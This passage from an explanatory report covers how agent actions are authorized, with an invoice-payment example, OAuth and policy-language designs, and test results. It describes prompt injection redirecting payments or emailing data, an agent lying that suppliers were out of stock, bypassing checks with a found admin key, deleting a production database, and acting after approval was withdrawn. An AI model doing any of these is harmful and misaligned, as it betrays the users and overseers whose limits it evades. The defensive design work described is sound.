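*Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South et al., 2025) extends OAuth and OpenID Connect, the login standard built on OAuth, with credentials for agents. The design keeps the user's identity separate from the agent's and links them with a delegation token that limits the agent's authority. The paper also proposes turning permissions written in ordinary language into access rules that people can inspect.

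### Extending OAuth or carrying signed permissions

All of these proposals build on OAuth or fit alongside it. Some engineers prefer a signed capability, a portable permission that states what its holder may do and to which resource. Dana could sign a statement that lets the payment agent, identified by its key, pay up to $4,800 for invoice 1047 into a named account before 10:05. If that agent needed another agent's help, it would add and sign a narrower statement for the other agent. The payment system would check every signature and limit in the chain without calling an authorization server. UCAN and Biscuit, two open token formats, support this kind of narrowing.

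Verifiable credentials are also portable, but they are signed statements about their holder. Dana's employer might certify that she works in accounts and may appoint a payment agent. A bank that trusts the employer's signature could check the statement, but it would still have to decide what an accounts clerk's agent may do.

The confused deputy problem is the best argument for capabilities. An agent's general permission to create payments also covers payments prompted by an injected instruction. If the agent holds only a capability for one invoice and one account, a redirected payment fails because no permission covers it. The receiver can also verify attenuation directly, whereas under RFC 8693 it has to trust the authorization server and ignore earlier actors.

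The best argument for OAuth is that it lets a company cut off an agent after something has gone wrong. If the payment agent starts misbehaving, the company can tell its authorization server to stop issuing it tokens, and if tokens are short-lived, the agent soon loses access everywhere. A signed capability works until it expires, unless every receiver checks a list of revoked capabilities, which someone has to run a server to provide. Companies also already have authorization servers and staff who understand them. Kasselman and colleagues worry that separate new schemes for agents would repeat old work and fail to interoperate.

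OAuth with transaction tokens seems the better choice for Dana's company. The company controls most of the systems involved and needs a quick way to cut the agent off, and transaction tokens supply much of the detail that makes capabilities attractive. The case for capabilities is stronger when a chain runs through several companies that share no login provider, because Parecki and colleagues' grant depends on a shared provider and each additional company may require a new grant.

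Under either approach, something must turn Dana's request into a precise permission. Kasselman and colleagues expect a planning step to do this before the agent asks for access, but their draft does not specify how. Dana's message gives the invoice number and the amount, but not the destination account. If the language model takes the account number from the invoice, a false number could end up in the permission, and a payment to the wrong account would then pass every later check.

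## Authorizing each action

A payment system has to check an account number supplied by an agent against the company's own records, because it cannot otherwise tell whether the number is right. It then has to decide whether to make the payment at all. *Agentic Identity and Access Management* (2026), a paper from the industry group Coalition for Secure AI, divides such a decision into four parts, which engineers often call subject, action, resource and context. The subject here is the payment agent, because it makes the request, even though the `sub` field in its token names Dana.

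| Part | For invoice 1047 | Where the payment system gets it |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | The payment agent, acting for Dana | The token |
| Action | Create a payment | The request |
| Resource | Invoice 1047, its status and its supplier | The number from the request, the rest from the invoice system |
| Context | $4,800 and the destination account | The request, checked against the supplier register |

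The payment then goes through these steps:

1. The agent's application sends the payment system its token and a request to pay $4,800 for invoice 1047 into a particular account.
2. The policy enforcement point, which every payment has to pass through, holds the request. It checks the token's signature, expiry time and audience.
3. It looks up the invoice and the supplier in the company's records.
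4. It sends the four parts to the policy decision point.
5. The decision point compares them with the company's rules and answers "permit".
6. The enforcement point instructs the bank. If the answer had been "deny", it would have returned an error to the agent's application.

The third step matters because a document can supply facts without authority over the decision. In an example from *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026), an agent may get a permitted recipient's address from a trusted directory, but it may not add a second recipient on the basis of a retrieved document. Similarly, an invoice can show what a supplier wants, but it can't serve as approval of the supplier.

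The language model takes no part in the decision. A company could instead write its rules into the model's instructions. *If Agents Were Angels, No Governance Would Be Necessary* (Millstone, Akidau and colleagues, 2026) measured how well that works by testing four models on simulated versions of two workplace systems. Six written rules mostly reduced what the agents disclosed. The share of runs in which the final answer repeated a protected value fell from 27.5% to 3.7%. But protected data still reached the model in 52.1% of runs, compared with 55.1% without the rules, and agents still made forbidden changes in 5.5%, compared with 8.1%. When the researchers put a policy check between the agents and the systems, no protected data reached the model and the agents made no forbidden changes. The researchers work for Redpanda, a software company that uses a similar policy check in production.

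### A genuine token and an unapproved supplier

Suppose invoice 1047 came from Harrow Supplies, a firm the company's purchasing team has never approved. A manager approved the invoice because the goods had arrived, and didn't check the firm. Company policy forbids the payment, but the payment system doesn't check suppliers, perhaps because its engineers expected the agent to do it.

The payment system verifies the token's signature, confirms that the token is current and meant for it, and finds the permission `payments.create`. It pays, and writes this to its log:

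```
time=2026-10-07T10:02:11Z  actor=payment-agent
on_behalf_of=dana@company.example  action=payments.create
invoice=1047  amount=4800.00  supplier="Harrow Supplies"
token=valid  result=paid
```

Every field in this log entry is accurate. The right agent made the payment under a genuine delegation from Dana, but the company had forbidden it. An auditor who searched the log for unknown agents or invalid tokens would find nothing wrong with the entry.

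Zhou and Zhang describe the same failure with email. A user lets an agent send one summary to Alice, and the system records that policy correctly, but then issues a credential that says only "may send mail". The mail service validates the credential correctly and has no way of knowing about Alice. They state the condition that such a system has to meet as

α(E(M(P))) ⊆ ⟦P⟧

P is the approved policy, and M(P) is the set of credentials and checks that implement it. E(M(P)) is everything those credentials and checks would let through, α restates those effects in the policy's own terms, and ⟦P⟧ is everything the policy allows. The payment to Harrow Supplies is in α(E(M(P))) but not in ⟦P⟧. An implementation that blocks some permitted payments still meets the condition, but it prevents some useful work.

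Engineers can test the condition automatically only if they write the policy and each tool's effects in a sufficiently restricted formal language, and if no tool can bypass the checks. They also have to keep the descriptions current, because a tool's effects may change while its name and inputs stay the same, for example if it starts forwarding data to an outside service.

The remedy in Dana's company is simpler because the payment system can look up the supplier itself. In the Coalition for Secure AI's example of an invoice agent, the payment service checks the agent's role, the amount and a list of approved suppliers. The coalition recommends making these checks at every hop and at the final system, since a check only at the entry point misses requests that arrive another way.

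### One rule in five forms

In English, the company's rule might be that the payment agent may pay an approved invoice of up to $5,000 if the company has approved the supplier and the money goes to the account on the supplier register. The form in which the rule is written partly determines how much of it a system can enforce.

**A role** groups permissions by job:

```
payment-agent has role invoice-payer
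invoice-payer may create payments
```

**An OAuth scope** puts a similar permission in the token:

```
"scope": "payments.create"
```

Neither form includes the supplier. The company could define narrower roles and scopes, such as one for small payments, but it would soon need a new one for each combination of conditions.

**Rich Authorization Requests (RAR)**, which the IETF published as RFC 9396, let an application ask for a structured permission. NIST traces them to concern about coarse, fixed scopes. For Dana's payment the application might request:

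```
"authorization_details": [{
  "type": "invoice_payment",
  "actions": ["create"],
  "locations": ["https://payments.company.example"],
  "invoice": "1047",
  "amount": { "currency": "USD", "value": "4800.00" },
  "supplier": "S-311",
  "account": "account-on-register"
}]
```

This describes one payment, but the company's rule covers all of them. The authorization server must still check whether supplier S-311 has approval before it grants the request, and the payment system must compare the payment it receives with the details in the token. If either ignores the extra fields, RAR gives no more protection than a scope.

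**Next Generation Access Control (NGAC)** represents policy as a graph. Booth and colleagues list it among the standards that NIST's project may use, and describe a single graph of users, objects, attributes and policy classes. A simplified version of the rule would be:

```
payment-agent   belongs to   Invoice payers
invoice 1047    belongs to   Payable invoices
Invoice payers  may {create payment} on  Payable invoices
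```

The company would put an invoice in "Payable invoices" only if it met the conditions on approval, supplier and amount. NGAC also lets events trigger policy changes, so withdrawing a supplier's approval could remove all of that supplier's invoices from the group. But group membership is an awkward way to check an account number, and it would be better for the payment system to take the number from the register.

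**Cedar**, a policy language from Amazon, can state the conditions directly:

```
permit (
  principal == Agent::"payment-agent",
  action == Action::"createPayment",
  resource is Invoice
)
when {
  resource.approved &&
  resource.supplier.approved &&
  context.amount <= 5000 &&
  context.account == resource.supplier.account
};
```

In Cedar, "principal" means the caller, which here is the agent. *AutoCedar* (2026) explains that Cedar rules either permit or forbid, and that a validator checks them against a schema, a list of the types and attributes that rules may mention. The validator would detect a misspelled attribute but not a missing line about the supplier.

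| Form | Can state | Still depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Role | What kind of action this agent may take | A separate check of invoice, supplier, amount and account |
| OAuth scope | The same, in a token for one service | The same |
| RAR | The exact payment | A server that verifies the details before granting them |
| NGAC | Which groups of agents may act on which groups of invoices | Correct and current group membership |
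| Cedar | Conditions on the agent, the invoice and the request | Correct facts from the company's records |

Cedar does not store earlier decisions. *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code* (2026) points out that this limits rules about the order of an agent's steps. Rules about daily spending totals have the same problem. Another system has to keep the history and pass it to Cedar as context. For example, a rule in *OpenKedge* (2026) forbids an agent to update a record if a person changed it within the past hour and the agent's trust score is below 0.8. The surrounding system supplies both facts.

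RAR and Cedar work well together. The authorization server could use a Cedar rule to decide whether to issue the detailed permission, and the payment system could apply the rule again when the payment arrives. For the payment agent, the second check matters more because it happens just before the money moves.

### AuthZEN and the Model Context Protocol

The enforcement point and the decision point often come from different vendors. AuthZEN, the OpenID Foundation's Authorization API, standardizes the messages between them. A request about Dana's payment might be:

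```
{
  "subject":  { "type": "agent", "id": "payment-agent" },
  "action":   { "name": "create_payment" },
  "resource": { "type": "invoice", "id": "1047" },
  "context":  { "on_behalf_of": "dana@company.example",
                "amount": 4800,
                "account": "account-on-register" }
}
```

The policy engine returns `{ "decision": true }` or `{ "decision": false }`. A common format would let the company replace its policy engine without rewriting the payment system, and would let several systems use the same rules. AuthZEN doesn't define those rules or ensure that the facts in a request are true.

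The Model Context Protocol (MCP) covers an earlier stage, when a tool server decides whether to accept a token. Model Context Protocol (2026) gives a protected MCP server the role of an OAuth resource server, the service that accepts tokens. *Authorization Security Considerations* (Model Context Protocol, 2026), part of the July 2026 version, sets three main requirements for those tokens. The client must name the target server in the `resource` field of every token request. The server must reject any token not issued for it. If the server calls another service, it must get a separate token for that service and never forward the one it received.

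Without these requirements, whoever ran a calendar server could try to use the agent's token at the payment server. But the requirements work only if the authorization server supports binding a token to one audience.

The July version also requires a client to check the issuer's name when an authorization response includes one, according to the Agentic AI Foundation, which oversees the protocol. This helps protect against mix-up attacks, in which a hostile authorization server tricks a client into sending it a code or token issued by a legitimate one. Model Context Protocol documentation recommends starting with the minimum scopes and requesting more when a task needs them.

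A payment server could follow all of this and still pay Harrow Supplies, because the token would be genuine, current and addressed to the right server. Zhou and Zhang place MCP's authorization rules among the standards that cover authentication and coarse scopes but leave detailed operations to other mechanisms.

### Least privilege when the steps are unknown

The Cedar rule above was easy to write because Dana's task is narrow. If she asked the agent to "sort out the overdue invoices", nobody could list in advance which records it would need or whom it would have to email. Booth and colleagues asked industry how a company can establish least privilege for an agent whose actions it can't fully predict.

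*Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (2025) adds that there may be nobody qualified to write the rules. A phone app's developer can declare what the app needs, but an agent may have only a request typed by a user with no security training. Agents typically get access to all their tools for every task.

Agents don't reliably choose the modest option either. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) cites a test of 11 agents across 544 scenarios, in which six of the agents picked an over-privileged tool more than 30% of the time when a lesser one would have done. For this reason Zhou and Zhang want permissions to influence the plan itself. If G is the set of permissions already granted and A(π) is the set that a plan π needs, the agent should look first for an adequate plan with

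A(π) ⊆ G

and ask for more only if it finds none. To check one invoice, the payment agent could read that invoice or download the whole ledger. Trimming the permissions of the second plan to exactly what it needs would still leave the agent with the whole ledger.

**Just-in-time grants** give an agent a permission when it needs it and revoke it soon afterwards. The payment agent might start with read access only and request the right to pay once it has found the invoice. This shortens the time in which a thief or an injected instruction could use that right. Just-in-time grants don't narrow the permission itself, and they provide little protection while the agent is working if the server grants every request automatically.

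**Task-scoped permissions** depend on the agent's current task. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends them over permissions tied to a lasting agent identity. Noyan (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents*, tested the idea on tasks from an invented company with six departments. A small language model, trained on 500 example tasks, read the descriptions of 100 others and predicted which of 15 permissions each one required. Noyan's design makes this prediction before the agent starts work. Noyan weighted each permission by its risk. Compared with granting all 15, limiting permissions by department reduced the weighted exposure by 27.9%, and adding the task predictions increased the reduction to 84.4%.

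The predictions also removed at least one necessary permission in 21% of the test tasks, and the 84.4% figure counts these mistakes as removed exposure. Noyan had decided beforehand that a usable system should stay below 10%. Claude Haiku 4.5, a larger general-purpose model, removed a necessary permission in only 11% of tasks, but it granted an unnecessary one in 42%, compared with 23% for the small model. An accounts department would probably not accept an agent that failed one task in five, and staff would be tempted to turn the limits off.

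### Policies generated from the task

Shi, He and colleagues (2025), in *Progent*, go further and check the arguments of every tool call. A language model writes a policy from the user's request, and ordinary code then compares each call with it. Applied to Dana's request, it might work like this:

1. The policy model reads "pay approved invoice 1047 for $4,800". It allows the agent to look up that invoice, read the supplier register, and make a payment of $4,800 for that invoice to any account.
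2. The register returns the supplier's account number, and the policy model proposes limiting the payment to that account. This only removes permissions, so Progent applies it automatically.
3. A line in the invoice tells the agent to email the supplier list to an outside address. If the line also fools the policy model, it may propose allowing email. That adds a permission, so the change needs approval.

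Progent tells the two kinds of change apart with an SMT solver, a program that works out whether logical formulas can be true. If A(P) is the set of tool calls that policy P allows, Progent accepts a new policy P′ without approval only when

A(P′) ⊆ A(P)

The agent's permissions can therefore grow only if an approver agrees. But narrowing them can also be harmful. If the policy model in step 2 took the account number from a false invoice instead of the register, it could limit the payment to the thief's account. Progent would apply this change automatically because it narrows the first policy, which was already too broad because it allowed any account.

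Shi and colleagues tested Progent on two collections of simulated tasks in which attackers plant instructions in the data. On AgentDojo, which includes banking, email and travel tasks, Progent reduced the share of successful attacks from 39.9% to 1.0%. On ASB, it reduced the share from 70.3% to 3.9%, and many of the remaining failures involved hostile tools whose names and descriptions closely resembled those of legitimate ones. The agents completed about as many legitimate tasks as they did without Progent.

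In those tests, the system approved every expansion automatically, to imitate a careless user. The results are therefore evidence that GPT-4o wrote fairly good policies, but they barely test the guarantee that permissions can't grow without approval. The first policy, with no later changes, reduced the attack success rate on AgentDojo to 2.5%. When a person reviewed the policies, no attacks succeeded. Only 6% of policy changes were expansions, which suggests that review needn't take much time, at least on tasks like these.

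*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) objects that Progent's guarantees depend on correct and complete policies, and that hostile text in a tool's output may cause an update to loosen those policies. The approval step guards against this only if the approver sometimes rejects updates.

Later systems try to control where each part of a permission comes from. In *LLM Agent Capabilities Should Follow Task Intent and Context Source*, Zheng, Zhang and Mao (2026) have a model generate short-lived permissions in which each source may fill in only certain fields. A supplier's invoice might supply an invoice number but never a destination account, which would address the false narrowing described above. They report that their system blocked the violations they tested and rejected no harmless actions. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*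 (2026) describes two other systems, AgenTRIM, which filters the available tools at each step, and PAuth, which derives a precise set of permissions from the wording of the task. With PAuth, an ambiguous or manipulated request could still produce overly broad permissions.

The same paper says the field has no agreed way to evaluate these systems, and calls on researchers to measure wrongly refused actions, delay and the burden on users along with blocked attacks. The trials by Millstone and colleagues show why these measures are needed, because their policy check, written in Cedar, cut security failures from 57.6% of runs to 0.2%, but the share of tasks that agents fulfilled also fell, from 79.1% to 60.9%. Part of that fall was intended, since 12 of the 71 tasks involved something that the policy was supposed to refuse or hold. On the 54 tasks where the policy should have let the agent continue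 with restricted data, agents fulfilled 71.7%. Only five tasks needed no intervention, too few to estimate how often the check would obstruct ordinary work.

### Answers built from permitted records

Even when each action is authorized separately, an agent can combine the results to infer information its user may not see. Suppose Dana may see each department's monthly payroll total and the staff directory, but not anyone's salary. One person joined the legal department in September, and nobody else's pay changed. An agent with Dana's permissions could subtract the August total from the September total and tell her the new employee's salary. The decision point would have permitted every request. Dana could have done the same subtraction by hand, but an agent can try thousands of such combinations, and may find one that reveals a salary while answering a harmless question.

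Booth and colleagues ask how to judge the sensitivity of data that an agent has combined, and whether the user may see the result. Millstone and colleagues found small cases of this problem despite their policy check. In four of 1,065 runs, the final answer contained a protected email address that the model had never received. The agents had worked out the address from a visible name and the usual format of the company's addresses. In another run, the check hid a field of email addresses but let the agent filter by it. The agent searched for parts of addresses and learned from the number of matches which ones existed.

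One defense is to label data and track the labels through the agent's work, as several systems in Zhou and Zhang's survey do. An answer normally inherits the restrictions of all the data used to produce it. This protects records that the agent can read but Dana can't, because an answer that uses one is restricted too. It doesn't help with the payroll totals, because Dana is allowed to see both of them and so can also see any answer that inherits only their labels.

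Millstone and colleagues suggest less precise counts, minimum group sizes and limits based on earlier queries, but they tested none of these. A minimum group size wouldn't protect the newcomer's salary, because each total covers the whole legal department and only the difference between the totals concerns one person. The company would need a record of what Dana and her agents had already asked, or a specific rule against comparing those two months. Someone would have to think of that rule first, and I know of no general method for finding all such combinations of queries in advance.

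### What an agent does within its reach

A commenter on NIST's blog post argued that permissions can't control an agent's actions, because they "control the reach but not what the agent does" with it. This is true of a scope such as `payments.create`.

The objection weakens as rules become more precise. Under the Cedar rule, the agent can only pay an approved invoice into the approved supplier's registered account, or not pay it. This leaves little behavior to control, except for amounts and facts that have changed since the approval. A rule this precise would make the agent useless for a task that needs judgment.

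Suppose Dana asks the agent to choose the best of three approved laptop suppliers. A supplier could fill its product page with text that persuades the agent to prefer its laptops, and each tool call would still be within the permissions that the task requires. Shi and colleagues say that Progent can't stop this kind of attack. Progent also doesn't check the agent's written answers, so it wouldn't catch the agent falsely telling Dana that the other two suppliers were out of stock.

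An agent may also be able to do more than its permissions allow. NIST warns that an agent under strict limits might still exploit a vulnerability or find forgotten credentials. A rule applies only to calls that pass through an enforcement point. If the payment agent found an old administrator key for the bank's own interface, it could pay Harrow Supplies without sending a request through the payment system, which would then have no chance to refuse it.

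## Permitted actions that are too large or rest on outdated information

Even when every payment passes through the payment system, its rules may permit a payment that the company would never want. Suppose the payment agent may pay any approved invoice, and the system doesn't check the amount. The agent adds a zero to the amount on invoice 1047 and requests $48,000 instead of $4,800. The payment system confirms that the agent is acting for Dana, that it may create payments and that the invoice is approved, so it pays the $48,000.

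### A cap and a daily limit

The company's $5,000 cap would stop that payment, but not a $4,900 payment on a $490 invoice. The payment system should therefore also compare each payment with the invoice amount. The company's Cedar rule doesn't do this, but one more line would add the check.

Neither check would stop nine payments of $4,900. A supplier might split one order into nine invoices to stay below the cap, and a manager who sees them one at a time might approve them all. Together they come to $44,100. The $20,000 daily limit stops the fifth:

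| Payment | Amount | Day's total if paid | $5,000 cap | $20,000 daily limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $4,900 | $4,900 | Permit | Permit |
| 2 | $4,900 | $9,800 | Permit | Permit |
| 3 | $4,900 | $14,700 | Permit | Permit |
| 4 | $4,900 | $19,600 | Permit | Permit |
| 5 | $4,900 | $24,500 | Permit | Deny |

Payments six to nine would fail for the same reason, though a later payment of $400 would still go through.

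The company also has to define "daily". If the total resets at midnight, the agent can pay $19,600 at 11:55 p.m. and another $19,600 ten minutes later. A limit on the previous 24 hours prevents this, but the payment system has to store the time of each payment as well as the total.

### Several agents and one limit

The payment system can apply the cap by looking at a single request. For the daily limit, it also has to look up the day's total and pass it to Cedar. This can go wrong when two copies of the agent ask at almost the same time:

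1. The day's total is $14,700.
2. Copy A requests $4,900. The payment system reads the total, works out that the payment would bring it to $19,600, and permits it.
3. Before the payment system has recorded A's payment, copy B also requests $4,900. The payment system reads $14,700 again and permits this payment too.
4. Both payments go out, and the real total is $24,500.

*Stateful Governance for Concurrent Agentic Systems* (Peng and Wu, 2026) calls this stale authorization. An ordinary database may not detect the conflict, because the two payments can come from different accounts and change different records.

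The remedy is to keep one shared counter and to check and update it in a single atomic step, meaning that no other operation can come between the check and the update. In a database, the step might look like this:

```
UPDATE daily_totals
SET spent = spent + 4900
WHERE agent = 'payment-agent'
  AND day = '2026-10-07'
  AND spent + 4900 <= 20000;
```

If two copies send this command at the same time, the database makes the second command wait for the first. The second command then finds a total of $19,600 and changes nothing, and the payment system refuses the payment.

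Peng and Wu tested two ways of enforcing a budget that allowed 50 transfers, with 256 transfers competing for it. When the application read the total and passed it to Cedar, about 81 transfers went through on average. Cedar evaluated each one correctly, but the total it received was already out of date. When the check and the update happened together, exactly 50 went through.

Making agents wait for one another slows them down, but only those that share a limit need to wait. In Peng and Wu's tests, with each operation taking 10 milliseconds, the system handled 52.7 operations a second with a single lock on the whole system and 86.4 with a separate lock for each budget.

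A bank transfer is harder to protect because the company can't include it in its own database operation. The payment system could instead reserve $4,900 of the limit, instruct the bank, and then confirm or release the reservation. If the bank never answers, the payment system should keep the reservation until someone finds out what happened. Peng and Wu recommend a procedure like this but leave its design and testing to future work.

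Reservations also help when a payment is waiting for a manager's approval. In another of Peng and Wu's tests, transfers waited one second for approval while others competed for the same budget. A second check after approval prevented overspending, but by then the competing transfers had used the money, so every approval was wasted. With reservations, all the approved transfers went through.

### Rows, messages and machines

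Actions other than payments can also be too large. NIST warns that an agent with broad access may delete entire datasets or codebases. Limiting the number of requests is a poor defense, because one request can have a very large effect. According to Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds*, the founder of the software company PocketOS said an agent had deleted its production database and all the backups stored with it in a single call.

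Limits should therefore count effects. The figures here are only illustrations:

| Action | Limit per request | Running limit | What a limit on requests would miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete database rows | 100 rows | 1,000 rows a day | One command that empties a table |
| Send messages | 20 recipients | 200 recipients a day | One message to a company-wide list |
| Change machines | 5 machines | 10% of machines an hour | One edit to settings that every machine shares |

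The system may have to work out the size of an effect before allowing it. A database can delete rows provisionally, count them and undo the deletion if there are too many. Nobody can reliably recall an email, so the mail system has to count the members of a mailing list before it sends a message to them.

These limits reduce the damage from a mistake but don't prevent the mistake. Deleting one row is within the limit, even if that row is the only record of a supplier's bank account.

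### An invoice cancelled at 10:04

The agent can also make a payment of the right size for a reason that no longer holds:

- **10:00.** The agent reads invoice 1047, which is approved.
- **10:04.** The purchasing team cancels the invoice because the goods were faulty.
- **10:06.** The agent requests the payment, and the payment system pays.

Programmers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use (TOCTOU) problem. A conventional program might pay the invoice within milliseconds of reading it, but an agent may spend the six minutes working on other invoices or waiting for Dana to answer a question.

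The payment system will find the cancellation if it looks up the invoice itself at 10:06, but not if it relies on the status in the agent's request or on a copy of the invoice records from the night before. Even if it does its own lookup, someone could cancel the invoice in the fraction of a second before the money moves.

In *Mind the Gap*, Lilienthal and Hong (2025) examined how often agents' tasks contain such gaps. They started with the 97 tasks in AgentDojo, the test collection that Shi and colleagues also used, and kept 66 that needed at least two tool calls. They then manually reviewed the correct sequence of calls for each task and labeled the task vulnerable if a later call assumed that something read by an earlier call hadn't changed. They found 56 vulnerable tasks and named the collection TOCTOU-Bench.

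The figure of 56 out of 66 shows how common the pattern is, but it isn't a failure rate, because nothing had to change during a task for it to count as vulnerable. Lilienthal and Hong also tested three defenses, with GPT-4o as the main model:

- **Rewriting the user's request** to discourage separate checks and actions reduced the number of vulnerable plans from 55 to 53.
- **Monitoring the sequence of tool calls** detected 25% of the vulnerable sequences in the reference solutions, and 14% of those that the agent itself planned. The monitor used only the tools' descriptions and didn't consider the user's request.
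- **Fusing two tools into one** reduced the average gap between the calls from 1.70 seconds to 0.07 seconds, because the model no longer had to respond in between.

With all three, the share of completed runs that contained a vulnerability fell from 12% to 8%. Both figures are surprisingly low, given that 55 of the 66 plans were vulnerable. They may count only cases the monitor detected, in which case the real shares are much higher.

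Fusing was the most useful of the three, but 0.07 seconds is still long enough for another program to change a record. Fusing also prevents the model from checking the first result before acting, so the fused tool needs its own rule for when to stop.

*Atomicity for Agents* (Jiang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested 10 open-source browser agents on pages that changed while the agents were working. In one test, agents were told to buy a ticket if it cost $600 or less. The price was $500 while the agent was planning, then changed to $700 before it clicked. In other tests, buttons moved or one-time passwords expired. All 10 agents failed in at least one of these three categories. Agents that selected page elements by name often coped with moved buttons, but this didn't help when the price had changed. *STT-Arena* (2026) also lists acting on an outdated state as a dominant failure in changing environments,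 with one model repeatedly retrying a blocked route.

Jiang and colleagues' defense monitors the page while the model plans and cancels the action if anything relevant changes. This reduces the time in which a change can go undetected from seconds to roughly a tenth of a second. A visitor can't stop a shop's page from changing, so only the shop can close the remaining gap, for example by accepting a maximum price with the order.

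### Conditional requests

Dana's company controls its invoice system, so it can make an update depend on the invoice not having changed. HTTP, the protocol that web services use, has a standard way to do this. The invoice system sends a version label, called an ETag, with the invoice. The agent's application returns the label in an `If-Match` field when it asks for a change:

```
PATCH /invoices/1047
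If-Match: "17"

{ "status": "paying" }
```

The cancellation at 10:04 changes the version to 18. At 10:06 the labels don't match, so the invoice system refuses the request with error 412, "Precondition Failed". http.dev advises the application to fetch the current version and apply its change to that version, because repeating the original request will always fail. Here, the application would find that the invoice was cancelled, and it should stop.

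The mechanism predates agents. Fielding described it in 2014 as a way to prevent "lost updates", in which one user accidentally overwrites another's work. The condition applies only to the resource at the address in the request, so putting `If-Match` on a payment agent's request for a new payment wouldn't check the invoice. The example therefore marks the invoice as "paying" first, so the invoice system can refuse to cancel it until the payment finishes. Some servers also don't enforce the condition. In a 2025 discussion on an Internet Engineering Task Force mailing list, Strauss questioned whether a recipient could safely ignore it. Developers should send an old label on purpose and confirm that the server refuses the request.

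A version check can also be too strict. If a colleague adds a note to invoice 1047 at 10:04, the version changes and the payment fails, although the invoice is still approved. The alternative is to check the conditions that matter at the moment of the change:

```
UPDATE invoices
SET status = 'paying'
WHERE id = 1047
  AND status = 'approved'
  AND amount = 4800;
```

The note wouldn't affect this command, but a cancellation would stop it. Another option is a lock, which makes everyone else wait while the payment system reads, checks and updates the invoice.

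In *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe*, Zheng, Long and colleagues (2026) compared these methods on 16 operations in a PostgreSQL database, such as restarting a job, deleting a file or granting someone a role. They had another program make a change just before the write or, if the method checked first, between the check and the write. Only some of these changes made the action unsafe.

| Method | Unsafe writes | Harmless changes that blocked the action | Safe completions |
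|---|---|---|---|
| No check | 45.5% | 0% | 54.5% |
| Check, then a separate write | 45.5% | 0% | 54.5% |
| Version number held by the application | 0% | 80% | 38.1% |
| Conditions checked within the write | 0% | 0% | 74.4% |
| Lock, then check and write | 0% | 0% | 89.8% |

Every harmful change arrived after the separate check, so the check worked no better than none. In practice, changes arrive at random. When Zheng and colleagues simulated this, agents that made the separate check wrote unsafely in at most 0.2% of attempts. In one of the busiest simulations, agents that made no check wrote unsafely in 66.0% of attempts. A separate check just before the write therefore prevents most accidents. An atomic check matters most when someone can time a change deliberately, or when even a rare mistake would be serious.

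The lock's high completion rate is partly misleading because the lock made the other program wait, so some harmful changes took effect only after the agent had acted. If the payment system locked invoice 1047 while the agent waited for Dana's answer, the purchasing team couldn't cancel the invoice at 10:04. Locks should therefore cover only the final check and write.

Zheng and colleagues also found that the language model shouldn't handle the version number. When the models supplied it, 4.9% of decisions led to unsafe writes, because a model sometimes gave a wrong number that happened to match the new version. When the application stored the number it had read, no unsafe writes occurred.

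Checking the conditions protects only against changes that someone thought to include in them. In a test of five hazards that the conditions didn't mention, such as an expired approval, all five got past this check. The version check stopped three of them. It missed the other two because they involved changes to different records, which left the version unchanged.

Making an action conditional on another record may not be enough either. In one test, an agent tried to delete a file while another program was adding a reference to it. The delete command itself checked for references, but all 100 deletions still went through when the two operations overlapped. The problem disappeared when both programs had to take the same lock first. An invoice system that stores suppliers separately could have the same problem if someone withdraws a supplier's approval during a payment.

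After refusing an unsafe action, the application can make repeat attempts less likely by reporting which condition failed and the current value. The models tried the action again 1.6% of the time when given this information, compared with 48.2% when told only that the version had changed and given a possibly outdated copy of the record.

### Permission that someone has withdrawn

Permissions also go out of date. Suppose the company revokes the payment agent's 60-minute token a moment after issuing it. Services that check tokens themselves may keep accepting it until it expires, so an agent that acts twice a minute could take up to 120 more actions. With a 5-minute token, it could take up to 10. The daily limit would stop most of these actions if they were payments of $4,900, but the company may have no such limit on emails or changes to supplier records.

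With five-minute tokens instead of one-hour tokens, each agent needs 12 tokens an hour instead of one, and an outage of more than five minutes at the authorization server stops every agent. Checking every action with the authorization server would make revocation take effect almost at once, but it would delay each action and make even a brief outage disruptive.

Another option is continuous revocation signals, which the authorization server sends to other services as soon as someone withdraws a permission. The OpenID Foundation's Continuous Access Evaluation Profile standardizes these messages. If a signal takes five seconds to arrive, an agent that acts every 30 seconds can take at most one more action. However, every service has to receive the signals and remember each revoked token until it expires. The company also has to decide whether a service should keep working when the signals stop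 arriving, which may mean missing a revocation, or stop, which means a network fault can halt payments. Using five-minute tokens as well seems sensible, because a lost signal then leaves the agent with at most five minutes of access.

The signal has to reach the service that carries out the action. Telling the agent is useful but unreliable, as Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects*, found with five language models. Each model worked through 18 tasks under instructions to make a change only while its approval and the conditions behind it still held. Partway through, someone withdrew the approval or changed one of the conditions. The models either heard nothing, received a notice or had a tool for checking the current status. This is how often they completed the task without authority:

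| Model | No signal | Notice | Status tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 25 of 36 | 1 of 36 | 2 of 36 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 30 of 36 | 0 of 36 | 22 of 36 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 17 of 22 | 0 of 23 | 17 of 27 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 34 of 36 | 10 of 36 | 32 of 36 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 26 of 36 | 15 of 36 | 26 of 36 |

Fable's totals are lower because its provider's safety filter blocked some of its runs. The status tool made a large difference only for GPT-5.6 Sol, which nearly always used it after the change. Most of Qwen's failures after a notice happened because it had sent the final request before the notice could arrive.

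When the service rechecked the agent's authority as part of the write, no unauthorized change went through. That result was guaranteed, because the service applied the same rule that Santos-Grueiro used for scoring. The useful finding is that the recheck added less than a millisecond on average, compared with a simpler authorization check, to operations that took about 50 milliseconds.

This recheck has to include the approval itself. If a manager withdraws approval in a separate system, the invoice's version stays at 17 and an `If-Match` check still passes. In Santos-Grueiro's solution, the approval system issues a single-use permission for the exact action, and the other service uses it up as it makes the change. A permission already issued still works until it expires, even if the manager then withdraws approval, so its lifetime should be very short.

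Commercial products have had similar faults. Santos-Grueiro collected 17 security advisories for flaws in Cursor, OpenClaw and Claude Code, all since fixed. In 12, the approval never covered what the agent did. In the other five, the approval remained in force after something relevant had changed. For example, OpenClaw could run a script that someone had rewritten after the user approved it.

### A production database deleted with permission

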